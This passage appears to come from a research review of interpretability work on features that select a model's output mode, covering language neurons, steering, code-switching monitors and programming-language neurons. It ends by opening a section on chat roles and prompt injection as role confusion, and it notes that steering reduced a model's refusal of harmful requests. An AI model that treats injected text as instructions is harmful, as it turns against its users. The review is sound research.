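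The layer of injection mattered as much as its strength. In Qwen3-4B, injection in layers 0 to 5 ruined the output, injection in layers 9 to 22 switched the language, and injection from layer 24 onwards did nothing. Liu and colleagues describe the model as committed to a language by then. But L25/F347, in layer 25 of the same model, switched the language on every prompt.

Liu's later formula suggests an explanation. The residual stream grows longer with depth, so a fixed strength of 50 turns it less in a late layer than in an early one. The apparent point of commitment might only be where this strength becomes too small. The neuron's vector may also affect the remaining layers in a way that the direction from the output weights doesn't. Repeating the injection with the strength measured in units of *B* would help to decide between these explanations.

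The method worked in only 3 of the 19 models. Liu and colleagues give three conditions that these models met and the others didn't:

1. The model had bilingual training.
2. Its *FFN/Skip ratio* was between 0.3 and 1.1.
3. The behaviour could be represented by a single direction.

The FFN/Skip ratio compares what the last feed-forward part adds along the direction with what was already in the stream when it reached the last layer:

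FFN/Skip = |*d* · *f*| / |*d* · *h*|

where *d* is the direction, *f* the output of the last feed-forward part and *h* the state entering the last layer. If *d* · *f* = 3 and *d* · *h* = 6, for instance, the ratio is 0.5. Liu and colleagues argue that a high ratio lets the last layer overwrite the injected signal, and that with a low one the signal already in the stream dominates.

These conditions describe the results better than they explain them. The researchers derived them from the same 19 models and did not use them to predict new cases. The second is also hard to apply. The ratio for language in Qwen3-4B, the paper's main success, is 0.20, which is outside the required range. The model's ratio for refusing harmful requests is 0.57, which is within the range, so the condition may refer to a different behaviour from the one being switched. The third is difficult to check without trying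 the injection.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures in Llama and Gemma models to a lack of bilingual training, which they define as balanced data in both languages and enough dedicated tokens for each. A simple lack of ability can't explain the failures, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, which Arora and colleagues tested in nine languages, including Chinese. The failures show that this direction doesn't control the output language in those models, though another direction or a set of neurons might.

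### Entering and leaving English

The neurons that move a model into English are largely different from those that move it out, so they don't act as a single two-way switch. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* tested this by steering models between English and six other languages. It set the source language's neurons to their average activation over the other languages, and the target language's neurons to their average activation in that language. An automatic language identifier then checked 400 outputs per language.

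The study compared three sets of English neurons: those with a negative average activation on English text, those with a positive one, and those selected by LAPE. The figures below are the average share of outputs in the intended language.

| Neurons | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Negative on English text | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Positive on English text (68 neurons) | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Selected by LAPE (61 neurons) | 0.01 | 0.97 |

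The 61 neurons that LAPE selects switched the model into English almost perfectly but were useless for switching it out. Someone who tested only the switch into English would have concluded that these neurons control whether the model writes English. The negative neurons were much better at switching the model out of English. The top 68 alone reached 0.76, so this advantage did not come from there being more of them. The same 68 reached only 0.43 when switching the model into English.

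*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* concludes that the positive neurons produce English, while the negative ones form a separate circuit for switching out of English. The results also fit a simpler account, in which the positive neurons are sufficient to start English output but not necessary to continue it. When the preceding text is in English, many other signals still favour English after those neurons' values are changed.

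Success rates varied widely between languages. Using the negative neurons switched the output from English to French in 90% of cases, but to Indonesian in only 57%. Using the positive neurons never produced French, Spanish, Vietnamese or Indonesian, but it produced Chinese in 39% of cases and Japanese in 49%. The language identifier checks only the language, so some outputs counted as successful may have been poor text.

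This experiment improves on Liu's by setting each neuron to an average taken from real text, so no single neuron had to reach an extreme value. As a control, the study shifted the same number of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, and this affected the loss only about 1% as much. The chosen neurons therefore carry information about language that the model uses at ordinary activation levels. But there are dozens of them for English alone, and the steering also changed the neurons of the other language.

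### Steering compared with asking

The usual way to get an answer in Chinese is to ask for one, so steering is useful in practice only if it does something that a request can't. In Liu's experiment, steering with the neuron always overrode conflicting requests, even an instruction to use only English. This shows how strong the intervention is, but not that it produces better Chinese than a request would. To test that, researchers would have to get answers to the same questions both ways and compare their accuracy.

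Within the control window, the steered Chinese was fluent and on topic, though Liu doesn't claim that the model kept all its other abilities. Near the collapse point, the output was still in Chinese characters but had become repetitive. A test that only counts Chinese characters would record this as a success. Liu reports that one earlier success with language injection at a fixed dose was in fact repetitive text.

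Even the usual check for repetition can fail here. It measures the share of word pairs in a text that are distinct, splitting the text into words at spaces. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so any Chinese text gets a perfect score, however repetitive. Liu used the share of distinct characters instead.

Steering can also change behaviour unrelated to language. When Liu and colleagues injected their direction at a strength of 50, the model's measured preference for refusing harmful requests fell by about half. At strengths up to 30, roughly where the language switch begins, the preference grew.

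Disabling one language's neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, by replacing their activations, lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice reading test in that language by 4.9 percentage points on average, while accuracy in the other languages barely changed. The model normally scored 47%, and guessing would give 25%, so it lost more than a fifth of its advantage over guessing. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 9.4 points. The reading test doesn't require the model to write in the language, so these neurons must also help it understand what it reads.

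### A switch or a lever

The results conflict less once we separate what an experimenter can do to a model from what the model does by itself.

| Study | What it changed or measured | Result | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | One neuron in Qwen3-4B | Chinese on 12 of 12 prompts | About a third of the state's length, or more |
| Liu and colleagues | One direction in 19 models | Worked in 3, with 99.1% success in Qwen3-4B | Fixed strength, above a threshold of about 30 |
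| Arora and colleagues | Contributions of all neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Hundreds encode language, none controls it alone | Ordinary runs |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* | Sets of neurons | 0.75 out of English and up to 0.97 into it | Averages from real text |

L25/F347 is a single neuron, the most compact a feature can be, and it changes the language of whole answers on every topic tried. The evidence that the model ordinarily uses it to choose a language is much weaker. To switch the language at once, the neuron has to contribute about a third as much as the rest of the state. Liu reports that in ordinary runs the alignment is close to zero for nearly all neurons, including those selected as likely controllers. This looks like the problem Shih and colleagues found with steering vectors, which worked only when they were far longer than any natural change.

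Ablation could settle the question, but existing results don't quite. Liu and colleagues removed the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B that they ranked as most important for language, and the output language did not change. Nor did it change when they removed 200. However, the top 50 were all in layers 32 to 35, so they did not include L25/F347. To test that neuron, one could repeat the experiment that Quirke and colleagues ran on the German neuron, by asking the model in English for a Chinese answer, fixing L25/F347 at its average value on English output, and checking whether the model still writes Chinese.

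The model's behaviour after Liu stopped the intervention also suggests that the neuron isn't where the model stores its choice of language. The model carried on in Chinese on 83 to 100% of prompts, but the Chinese text already in the answer was enough to keep it in that language. When Liu gave the unmodified model the opening of a Chinese answer, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, and it never did so after an English opening.

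For now, L25/F347 and the injected direction are best described as ways for an experimenter to change the output language. The model's own choice seems to depend on many neurons together with the text so far. Such neurons could still be useful for monitoring, since a feature's activation can rise before an unplanned change of language without causing it.

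## Unplanned switches of language

A model answering in Thai will occasionally write a Chinese word mid-sentence without being asked to. Researchers call this *unintended code-switching* or *language confusion*. The switch begins at an exact token, and the activation of the feature for the new language starts to rise before that token. This is the closest thing so far to a working early warning from a mode-selecting feature, though it is less clear whether the rise would be useful as a warning.

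### Counting the switches

Ordinary language-identification tools are unreliable on very short text and can miss a single foreign character. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, therefore identify switches by script. An answer that should contain no Chinese counts as a switch if it has even one Han character, and the same rule applies to Cyrillic letters for Russian and Hangul for Korean. The switching rate is the share of answers that count as switches. The method can't detect a switch from French into English, because both use the Latin alphabet.

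The measured rate of switching depends heavily on the unit of counting. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures confusion by token, by line and by whole response. If a Thai answer of 200 tokens contains one Chinese token, its token-level rate is 0.5%. The script rule counts the whole answer as a switch, while a tool that identifies the language of the full response will probably report Thai.

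Unplanned switches are uncommon but widespread when measured by the script rule. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models on translations that should contain no Latin letters. Stray Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.57% of answers from GPT-5-Chat, 2.27% from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct and none from Claude Sonnet 4.

Mixing is much more common when models reason at length. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found both Chinese and English in 77.4% of the solutions that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for Chinese versions of maths problems, but in only 0.6% of its solutions for the English versions. Some of this mixing helps. When the researchers blocked English tokens, accuracy on the Chinese versions fell by 5.6 percentage points, though on a set of Chinese exam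 questions the model did better in Chinese alone. A monitor that flagged every switch would therefore flag some that improve the answer.

### The rise before the first Chinese token

Deng and colleagues looked inside the model with SAE features, which they found by the subtraction score described in the previous section. An SAE computes a feature's activation in two steps:

*f* = *w* · *x* + *b*

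*a* = ReLU(*f*)

where *x* is the model's state, *w* is the vector that the feature uses to read it, and *b* is a constant. The first number, *f*, is the *pre-activation*. If *f* climbs from −4 to −1, the activation *a* stays at zero throughout, so anyone who watches only *a* sees nothing. Deng and colleagues use *f* because negative values also carry information about the state. The neurons that identify English by their negative values, in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, are a similar case.

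Researchers gave about 35,000 prompts in six languages to five open models with up to 9 billion parameters, and kept the answers that unexpectedly switched to Chinese. They aligned these answers at the first Chinese token and averaged the Chinese feature's pre-activation at each nearby position. In all five models, the average rose over the tokens before the first Chinese token.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on SAEs for Alibaba's models, adds that the average peaks at the switch and suggests that unusually high values may be a precursor. The report restates the *SASFT* analysis, which also came from Alibaba, so it is not independent confirmation.

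### Subtracting and adding the feature

To find out whether the feature affects the switch, Deng and colleagues changed the model's state at the token just before it. In the final layer, they replaced *x* with

*x* − λ*d*

where *d* is the Chinese feature's direction and λ sets the strength. The model then switched to Chinese less often, and larger values of λ had a larger effect. Subtracting the English feature made little difference.

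A reverse experiment added the Chinese feature at a random token in each of 100 answers that contained no Chinese. This caused switches to Chinese in every model, while adding the English feature had almost no effect.

The feature therefore passes the control test in both directions, which the German neuron in Pythia-70M has not done. But these experiments give little evidence about downstream use, because they change the final layer and no layer comes after it. Like the Hindi neuron in Llama's last layer, the feature may only promote tokens directly. Deng and colleagues call their method ablation, but it subtracts a fixed multiple of a direction, which is closer to steering. They found that the subtraction had to be large to work well, and they think this is because earlier layers also carry language features, which a change to the last layer doesn't affect.

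### Training the feature down

Large changes to a model's state can damage its other abilities, so Deng and colleagues moved the correction into training. Their method, also called SASFT, adds a term to the usual loss for fine-tuning:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ ReLU(*f* − α)

In this formula, *f* is the pre-activation of a feature for the unwanted language, α is the average of *f* on text in the language the model should be writing, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Suppose the Korean feature averages −3 on Thai text, so α = −3. A Thai token with *f* = −1 then adds 2 to the sum, and one with *f* = −4 adds nothing. If α were zero, neither token would add anything, even though the first is well above average.

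The clearest improvement was in Gemma-2-2B, which often switched to Korean after ordinary fine-tuning. The test covered 32,448 of its answers to Chinese, Thai and Japanese prompts.

| Training method | Answers containing Korean |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.45% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with a language reward | 3.44% |
| Fine-tuning with the feature loss, α = 0 | 1.99% |
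| Fine-tuning with a penalty on the probability of Korean tokens | 1.18% |
| SASFT | 0.73% |

The reward in the reinforcement learning was the percentage of words in the intended language. One stray word in a 300-word answer lowers it by only a third of a percentage point, which may be why the rate of switching hardly changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same reward cut switches to Chinese from 1.16% to 0.52% in one setting but raised switches to Korean from 0.37% to 0.95% in another.

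SASFT had the lowest rate of unplanned switches in 28 of 30 combinations of model, language and dataset, and it cut the rate by more than half in 23 of the 30. Five of the seven smaller reductions were for switches into Chinese. Scores on other tests usually changed by a few points in either direction, but some changed more. For example, Gemma-2-9B's translation score fell from 30.5 to 22.9 after training to reduce switches into Russian.

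The token penalty is the most informative comparison because it uses no internal feature. It achieved more than 80% of SASFT's reduction in the Korean case. The feature is therefore a better training target than the tokens alone, but much of the benefit comes from training the model to avoid a specific language. The version with α = 0 ignores every change below zero and did worse, which supports the choice of pre-activations.

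The signal also appears in more than one feature. The main experiments used two features in each of the last two layers, and training on several features or layers generally worked better than training on one. The top feature is fairly stable. In Gemma-2-2B, the directions for Chinese found by SAEs of different sizes and sparsity typically had cosine similarities above 0.85.

### A rising language or a weakening one

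A model could also switch languages because its control over the output language weakens. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, identifies two interacting processes. One tracks the target language, and the other represents the answer's meaning in a form shared across languages. Switches tend to happen when the meaning process becomes too influential and weakens control over the language. Fine-tuning a very small set of language-related neurons reduced the switching.

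On this account, a fall in the Thai feature might be a better warning sign than a rise in the Chinese one. Deng and colleagues tested a related idea by training models to activate the original language's features more strongly. This cut the rate at which Arabic answers slipped into Chinese from 1.04% to 0.26% in Qwen3-1.7B, but raised it from 1.14% to 1.31% in Gemma-2-2B. Training the models to activate the Chinese features less strongly lowered the rate in both, to 0.17% and 0.61% respectively. The two explanations are compatible, and a monitor could track the difference between the two features instead of either one alone.

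It is also uncertain which features to watch. *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models*, also from ICML 2026, compares three ways of choosing them: by how strongly they activate in a language, by how often they do so, and by descriptions that a language model writes for them. The study used *cross-layer transcoders*, which are similar to SAEs but have features that can write to several later layers. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, all three methods found features that could change the output language, and selection by frequency worked best overall. *SASFT* selects by strength, so its features may not be the best available. But the study compared how well features control the language, and its ranking may not hold for prediction.

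### How much warning the rise gives

Deng and colleagues report this rise only for answers that switched. They do not report how often the Chinese feature climbs just as high in answers that stay in Thai, so their data give no false-alarm rate. Since only about one answer in a hundred switches, even a low false-alarm rate could mean that most alarms are false.

False alarms seem likely whenever an answer discusses China or quotes a Chinese name. The *Qwen-Scope* report describes a similar problem with features for endless repetition, which were also highly active when the model repeated something for a good reason, such as restating a user's question.

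The gradual slope may also be an effect of averaging. If the feature jumps from 0 to 6 in three answers, but at a different distance from the switch in each, the average rises in three steps of 2.

| Position | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The average rises steadily over three tokens, but the rise isn't steady in any individual answer, and in answer C there is no rise until the last moment. Researchers would need the distribution across individual answers to measure lead time.

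In their text, Deng and colleagues support a lead time of one token, reporting that the feature is higher at position −1 than at earlier positions. A model chooses each token from its state at the previous token, so the state at position −1 produces the first Chinese token. A high value there leaves time to block that token, but it is part of the same computation that makes the switch. Nie, Schmid and Schuetze, in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025), trace language confusion to failures in the final layers, which would also leave little time to intervene.

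Chance also limits the warning, because models usually pick at random among their likely next tokens, in proportion to each token's probability. A monitor can detect that a switch has become more likely, but it can't predict whether it will happen. Zhang and colleagues examined points where Qwen3-8B had a token from another language among its likely candidates. That token was the model's first choice only 57% of the time, and a token in the right language was in the top three 99% of the time.

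Identifying the current language is much easier. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, used one direction in the final layer of two small models to tell pairs of languages apart with 96 to 100% accuracy. This figure measures how well the direction identifies the language of text the model is already processing, not the language it will write ten tokens later.

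### Predicting switches in advance

The gate that Zhang and colleagues built comes closest to a prospective test. This small network uses the model's final state before every token, in all answers, to predict which families of scripts are acceptable next. The system usually blocks likely candidate tokens from families that the gate rules out. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%.

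Human annotators picked out cases where Qwen3-8B had used English appropriately within text in another language, and the gate allowed 86.7% of them. It would have blocked the other 13.3%, which is something like a false-alarm rate. The gate predicts only which scripts would be appropriate for the next token, not whether the model is about to switch. Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a possible switch would help or harm the reasoning.

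No published study appears to have measured how many tokens in advance a language feature can predict a switch at a fixed false-alarm rate. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) apply a suitable method to repetition loops. They mark the token where each loop begins, set the alarm threshold on separate data so that at most a chosen share of answers without loops trigger it, and count only alarms raised before the loop as warnings. They then compare the result with alarms raised at random.

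With false alarms limited to 5%, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop in two models, but in a third model it came after the loop had begun. A standard score for how well a probe separates failed from healthy answers barely distinguished good probes from bad ones. In one model, the score stayed above 0.96 out of 1 at every layer, while the share of tokens flagged just before the loop varied sevenfold across layers. An alarm can therefore come long before some failures, but a language feature that separates Thai from Chinese perfectly might still give no warning before a switch.

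Language switches would suit this test well, because a program can find the first character in the wrong script without human annotation. The program can also discard an unwanted Han character as soon as the model generates it and sample again, which makes a one-token warning less useful in practice. An internal monitor would add most where the alphabet doesn't change, as when a Spanish answer switches to English. *SASFT* covers only languages with distinctive scripts, and Zhang and colleagues' gate treats all Latin-script languages as one family.

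## Programming language, code and output format

There is much less evidence of mode-selecting features for programming languages than for natural languages. Programming languages also overlap more, since they share an alphabet and many keywords, such as "for" and "return", while Thai and Chinese differ in every character. Researchers have found neurons that respond to one programming language, and sets of neurons that a model needs to write one, but only scattered signs that anything compact selects between languages. They have not found a feature that selects between code and prose, or between prose and a format such as JSON (a notation for structured data).

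### Neurons that recognise code

Gurnee and colleagues used probes to search the Pythia models for neurons that identify nine programming languages, including Python, Java and Go. They used 5,397 excerpts from files on GitHub and skipped the first 50 tokens of each because files often open with a licence in plain English. The probes did worst on HTML and XML, whose files tend to contain a lot of ordinary text.

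In Pythia-1B, neuron 3108 in layer 6 fired on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other languages that use it. Fixing the neuron at zero made the model worse at predicting Go and barely affected its predictions elsewhere, a result that resembles the one for French neurons. The Go result shows that the model uses the neuron when it reads Go, but not that raising the neuron's value would make a model writing Java switch to Go.

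The closest probes to a test of code against prose are those that identify the source of a text. Gurnee and colleagues took excerpts from nine parts of the Pythia training data, including GitHub, Wikipedia, patents and company emails, and looked for neurons that separated each source from the rest. A neuron that separates GitHub from the other sources may respond to code, but it could also respond to the subject matter. The same doubt applies to a neuron they found for US patent documents, which have their own layout, topics and legal style.

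Many of the code neurons were inactive inside comments, the notes that programmers write in ordinary language between lines of code. This suggests that they track whether the next words are code, since a feature for "this file contains code" would stay active in comments. An obvious next step would be to activate one of these neurons in the middle of a comment and see whether the model starts writing code. There seems to be no published experiment in which changing one neuron or direction switches a model between code and prose.

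A high score can also be misleading for neurons that detect document formats. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but fewer than half of the tokens that activated it were in titles. Most of the other tokens were in section headings, which are so rare in random text that they barely affected the score.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest to separating code from prose by intervention. The study applied LAPE, the entropy score for language neurons, to two Llama models, using code in 11 programming languages and English Wikipedia articles. Removing the English neurons made the models worse at predicting English but did little harm to their predictions of code, so English prose and code depend partly on different neurons. But the experiment measured predictions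 on existing text, so it doesn't show what determines whether a model will write a paragraph or a program.

### Removing a programming language

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, tested whether a model could still write a language after losing the neurons for it. They suspected that LAPE would work badly for code, because programming languages share constructs such as loops. Their alternative scores neuron *n* for language *L* by

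score(*n*, *L*) = average over code in *L* of |*a*| · |∂loss/∂*a*|

where *a* is the neuron's activation and the derivative measures how much a small change in *a* would alter the model's prediction error. If two neurons both have an activation of 2, and the derivative is 0.1 for one and 0 for the other, they score 0.2 and 0. LAPE can't tell them apart, since it records only whether a neuron is active. Yin and colleagues counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score there was at least 1.5 times its score for any other, and kept the highest-scoring ones.

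They then set these neurons to zero and gave Llama 3.1 8B standard programming problems, with three attempts at each. The model solved 46.3% of the Python problems with its Python neurons intact and 7.9% without them, a relative drop of 82.9%. Removing the Python neurons chosen by LAPE lowered the share only to 42.8%, a relative drop of 7.7%. The table gives the relative change in problems solved for three of the five languages tested.

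| Neurons removed from Llama 3.1 8B | Number | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, new score | 4,656 | −82.9% | −77.6% | −22.8% |
| Python, LAPE | 2,752 | −7.7% | −36.4% | −15.4% |
| Random | 4,656 | −18.4% | −8.9% | −10.5% |
| Go, new score | 315 | −3.9% | +7.5% | −87.7% |

The neurons chosen by the new score clearly matter more, and the random set shows that this isn't because there are more of them. But removing the "Python" neurons hurt Llama's JavaScript almost as much as its Python. The Go neurons are a better example of language-specific neurons, because there are only 315 of them and removing them did little damage to Python or JavaScript.

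The pattern changes in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Removing its 9,400 Python neurons had almost no effect on JavaScript but cut Python performance by 42.9%. Removing the same number of random neurons cut Python performance by 28.6%, so much of the loss may be general damage. The evidence for Go is stronger, with a drop of 94.0% compared with 18.7% for random neurons.

These experiments show which neurons a model needs to write working code, not how it chooses a language. A model without its Python neurons might write broken Python, correct Java or nonsense, and it would fail the Python tests in all three cases. If any of those neurons selected the language, some of the failures should be correct programs in another language. Checking this would require reading the failed answers, because the pass rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

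Some programming languages are too closely related to separate by ablation. Kargaran and colleagues couldn't find neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal harmed only Java or only C#. In CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further, mainly on code, removing more than 12,500 neurons for one language sometimes harmed the others more.

Two studies suggest that models process different programming languages in a shared way in their middle layers. Yin and colleagues compared Llama's internal states for the same program in different languages and found them most alike in roughly layers 8 to 15 of 32. Details of syntax were hardest to read from the internal state at around layer 9 and became easier to read in later layers. Kargaran and colleagues found that neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers.

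Neurons in such late layers can promote the tokens of one programming language, but few components come after them for them to gate. Information about which language to use must still reach these neurons. A feature in the middle layers that these methods missed might carry it, or attention might read it again from the code already written.

### Why code models write Python

A code model asked to sort a list usually writes Python if the request doesn't specify a language. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, investigated whether a small group of components is responsible for this preference. They tested 55 settings, each a combination of a model, an alternative language (Rust, C# or PHP), a set of prompts and a limit on the size of the search. The ten models were five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The components were attention heads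 and whole feed-forward blocks, so a single component can contain thousands of neurons.

Their preference score compares the probabilities of tokens that typically begin code in each language:

Δ = *P*(tokens typical of the alternative) − *P*(tokens typical of Python)

For example, "fn" begins a function in Rust and "def" begins one in Python. The score runs from −1, when the model is certain to continue in Python, to 1, when it is certain to continue in the other language.

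The main prompts came in pairs, one in Python and one in another language. Each prompt contained a short function followed by a comment naming the language, so the next token had to start another function. On the Rust pairs, CodeLlama-7B scored 0.82 after the Rust comment and −0.69 after the Python comment, a gap of 1.51. The gap averaged about 1.6 across the base models, out of a possible 2.

This gap mostly measures whether the model obeys the comment, although Kumar and colleagues present it as the size of the preference. A model with no default language could have a gap of 2 if it always followed the label. The researchers therefore also tried ten plain requests that named no language. The scores leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 cases, often only slightly. Those scores ranged from about −0.01 in CodeLlama-7B to −0.39 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. All three exceptions involved PHP.

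The gap in the same models fell from about 1.6 on the constructed prompts to about 0.01 or less on 128 pairs of real programs. The real excerpts ended at arbitrary points, where a word like "def" or "fn" was unlikely to come next in any language. Neither number measures how often a programmer will get unwanted Python.

### How many components the search may keep

To find the components responsible, Kumar and colleagues used a search with four steps:

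1. They ablated each component on the prompt in the alternative language and ranked the components by how far the score fell.
2. They kept the top 12, or in a second run the top 40.
3. They copied the activations of these components from that prompt into a run on the Python prompt. Starting with the components that had the largest individual effect, they added more until they reached 90% of the effect of copying them all. The resulting set is the *circuit*.
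4. They compared the circuit's effect with that of 30 random sets of the same size, and corrected for the number of tests.

The last step is necessary because copying almost any activations between prompts can move the score a little. The circuit beat the random sets in 1 of the 15 base-model settings with 12 components kept, and in 6 with 40 kept. The table lists those six settings and compares each circuit's effect with the full gap between the two prompts.

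| Model | Alternative language | Change in score | Share of the gap | Components in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Rust | 0.07 | 4% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | C# | 0.61 | 41% | 39 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | C# | 0.02 | 1% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | PHP | 0.05 | 3% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | PHP | 1.25 | 71% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | C# | 0.02 | 1% | 1 |

Beating random sets is an easy test to pass. Four of the six circuits closed less than 5% of the gap, and one of the other two needed 39 of the 40 candidates. Only the PHP circuit in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has three feed-forward blocks and one attention head, is both small and effective.

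The same search with a limit of 12 components missed this circuit, even though it has only four. This is probably because the first step ranks components by how much damage removing them does. A component will rank low if others can compensate for its loss, even if copying it into another run has a large effect.

An earlier version of the study used only the limit of 12 and the constructed prompts, and concluded that the preference had no compact source that could be used to change it. Claims about whether a behaviour is localised therefore depend on choices that papers often mention only in passing. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of limits. Their table gives a reason to report effect sizes too, since "6 of 15" sounds like much stronger evidence than one small circuit with a large effect.

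Significant results can be the opposite of the intended effect. In CodeLlama-7B, copying activations from C# prompts made the model more confident in Python. Five results across all the models and languages were reversed in this way, and in each case the search had failed to find a small subset and had kept every candidate. Activations from late layers are specific to the position in the text where the model computed them, so putting them elsewhere can disrupt the model. It then falls back on its most likely continuation, which is Python after a Python label.

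Kumar and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the change must make the model favour the other language outright. Copying the circuit's activations pushed the score above zero in 2 of the 45 settings with constructed prompts, both in versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Steering made a token of the other language the most likely one in 9 of 45. In three of the nine, adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, a change of natural size, was enough. The other six needed two to eight times as much. At four times or more, steering one model towards C# also put C# into answers to unrelated requests.

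Both tests used Python prompts that still contained the label, so later layers could read it again. The tests may therefore underestimate how easy it would be to change the default when a request names no language.

### An arithmetic neuron, and a search for a JSON neuron

The clearest single-neuron result in this area is Liu's finding that pushing neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B makes the model multiply when the prompt asks it to add, so that "6 + 7 =" would get the answer 42. The switch happens at an alignment of about 0.3, and the text collapses at about 0.84, much as with the neuron that makes Qwen3-4B write Chinese. Ten random neurons from the same layer never had this effect. With neuron 13312 pushed, the model still multiplied when the prompt included examples of correct addition.

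The model gives the right product for different pairs of numbers, so the neuron changes the operation rather than promoting one answer. The neuron therefore passes the breadth test, though only for a small family of outputs. By contrast, a neuron in Qwen3.5-2B had an equally clear effect but produced one stock reply, making the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible".

The change to multiplication is slower and less stable than the change to Chinese. No matter how hard Liu pushed the neuron, the product never appeared within the first six tokens of the answer, though it typically appeared by the eighth. When Liu stopped pushing, the model kept multiplying in only 8 to 33% of cases, whereas Chinese usually persisted. As with the Chinese neuron, the experiment doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses this neuron to make the choice.

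Liu then looked for a neuron that would make Llama answer in JSON instead of prose, counting an answer only if a program could parse it. None of the 1,200 neurons tested across eight layers had this effect. The model could write valid JSON when asked, and did so on all six prompts that requested it.

A second search covered all 57,344 neurons in four layers, an eighth of the model's total. Generating answers for each neuron would have taken too long, so Liu measured how much each one raised the score of an opening brace or similar token, then generated answers with the top 24 in each layer. Many of these neurons promoted braces, and one made the model start with a brace on half of its prompts. But the best neuron produced valid JSON on only one prompt in four. Starting with a brace evidently did not make the model go on to write JSON, whereas starting an answer in Chinese was usually enough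 to keep Qwen3-4B writing in Chinese.

A search for a neuron that reverses sort order also failed. Liu asked the model to sort lists from smallest to largest and tested 1,200 neurons. The best result was 2 of 12 lists reversed, and many different neurons reversed the same two. Both lists happened to start with their largest number, which made descending order an easy mistake. On other lists, pushing neurons mostly scrambled the order. Someone who hadn't read the outputs could have mistaken this result for a weak switch for sort order.

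A JSON switch may still exist, because Liu tested only single neurons in one model, not directions or sets of neurons. The wider screen also looked only at the first token, so it would have missed a neuron that works as slowly as the one for multiplication. But Liu found neurons for language and arithmetic and none for format or sorting, so researchers can't expect to find single-neuron control for every mode.

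### Separate neurons without a switch

Models use different neurons for different kinds of task, which might seem to imply that something chooses which to use. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language and formal, social and physical reasoning. Formal reasoning included arithmetic, logic and code tasks, such as predicting what a short Python function returns.

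For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the answer. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disabling the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain, but only 2.5% on tasks outside it. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests the division reflects more than differences in vocabulary.

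The finding supports the claim that tasks use different neurons, but not the further claim that a compact switch selects among them. A shared feature might turn on the arithmetic neurons, for example, or each neuron could respond directly to numbers and operators.

The method that Han and colleagues used could hardly have found a switch. It compares two versions of a problem with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimates each neuron's contribution as

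(activation on one version − activation on the other) × gradient

where the gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to the neuron. Both versions are arithmetic, so a neuron that represents "this is arithmetic" has about the same value on each. The difference is then close to zero, and so is the estimated contribution, even if every other arithmetic neuron depends on it. In the toy gate from the first section, this is like comparing two French phrases, which changes the evidence *e* but leaves the mode *m* the same.

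Finding a switch would require the opposite comparison, between different modes on the same problem. A researcher could ask for the same answer once in prose and once in JSON, look for features that differ, and then change one of them without changing the request. If that feature were a switch, the neurons that normally handle prose should become less active and those that handle JSON more active. The multiplication neuron would be a good place to start, because changing its activation is already known to change the operation when the arithmetic problem in the prompt stays the same.

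## Who is speaking: chat roles

A chat model must track who is speaking, because the same sentence can be an order when the user writes it and only information when it appears on a web page. The software around the model marks every speaker with tags. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the model's internal state depends much more on how a text is written than on its tag, although the tags would make it easy for a compact feature to represent the speaker.

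### Five roles in one stream of text

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier words, as a single stream of tokens. Tags divide the stream into *roles*. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) consider five roles in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

| Role | What it contains | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
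| System | The developer's instructions | Obey, even over the user |
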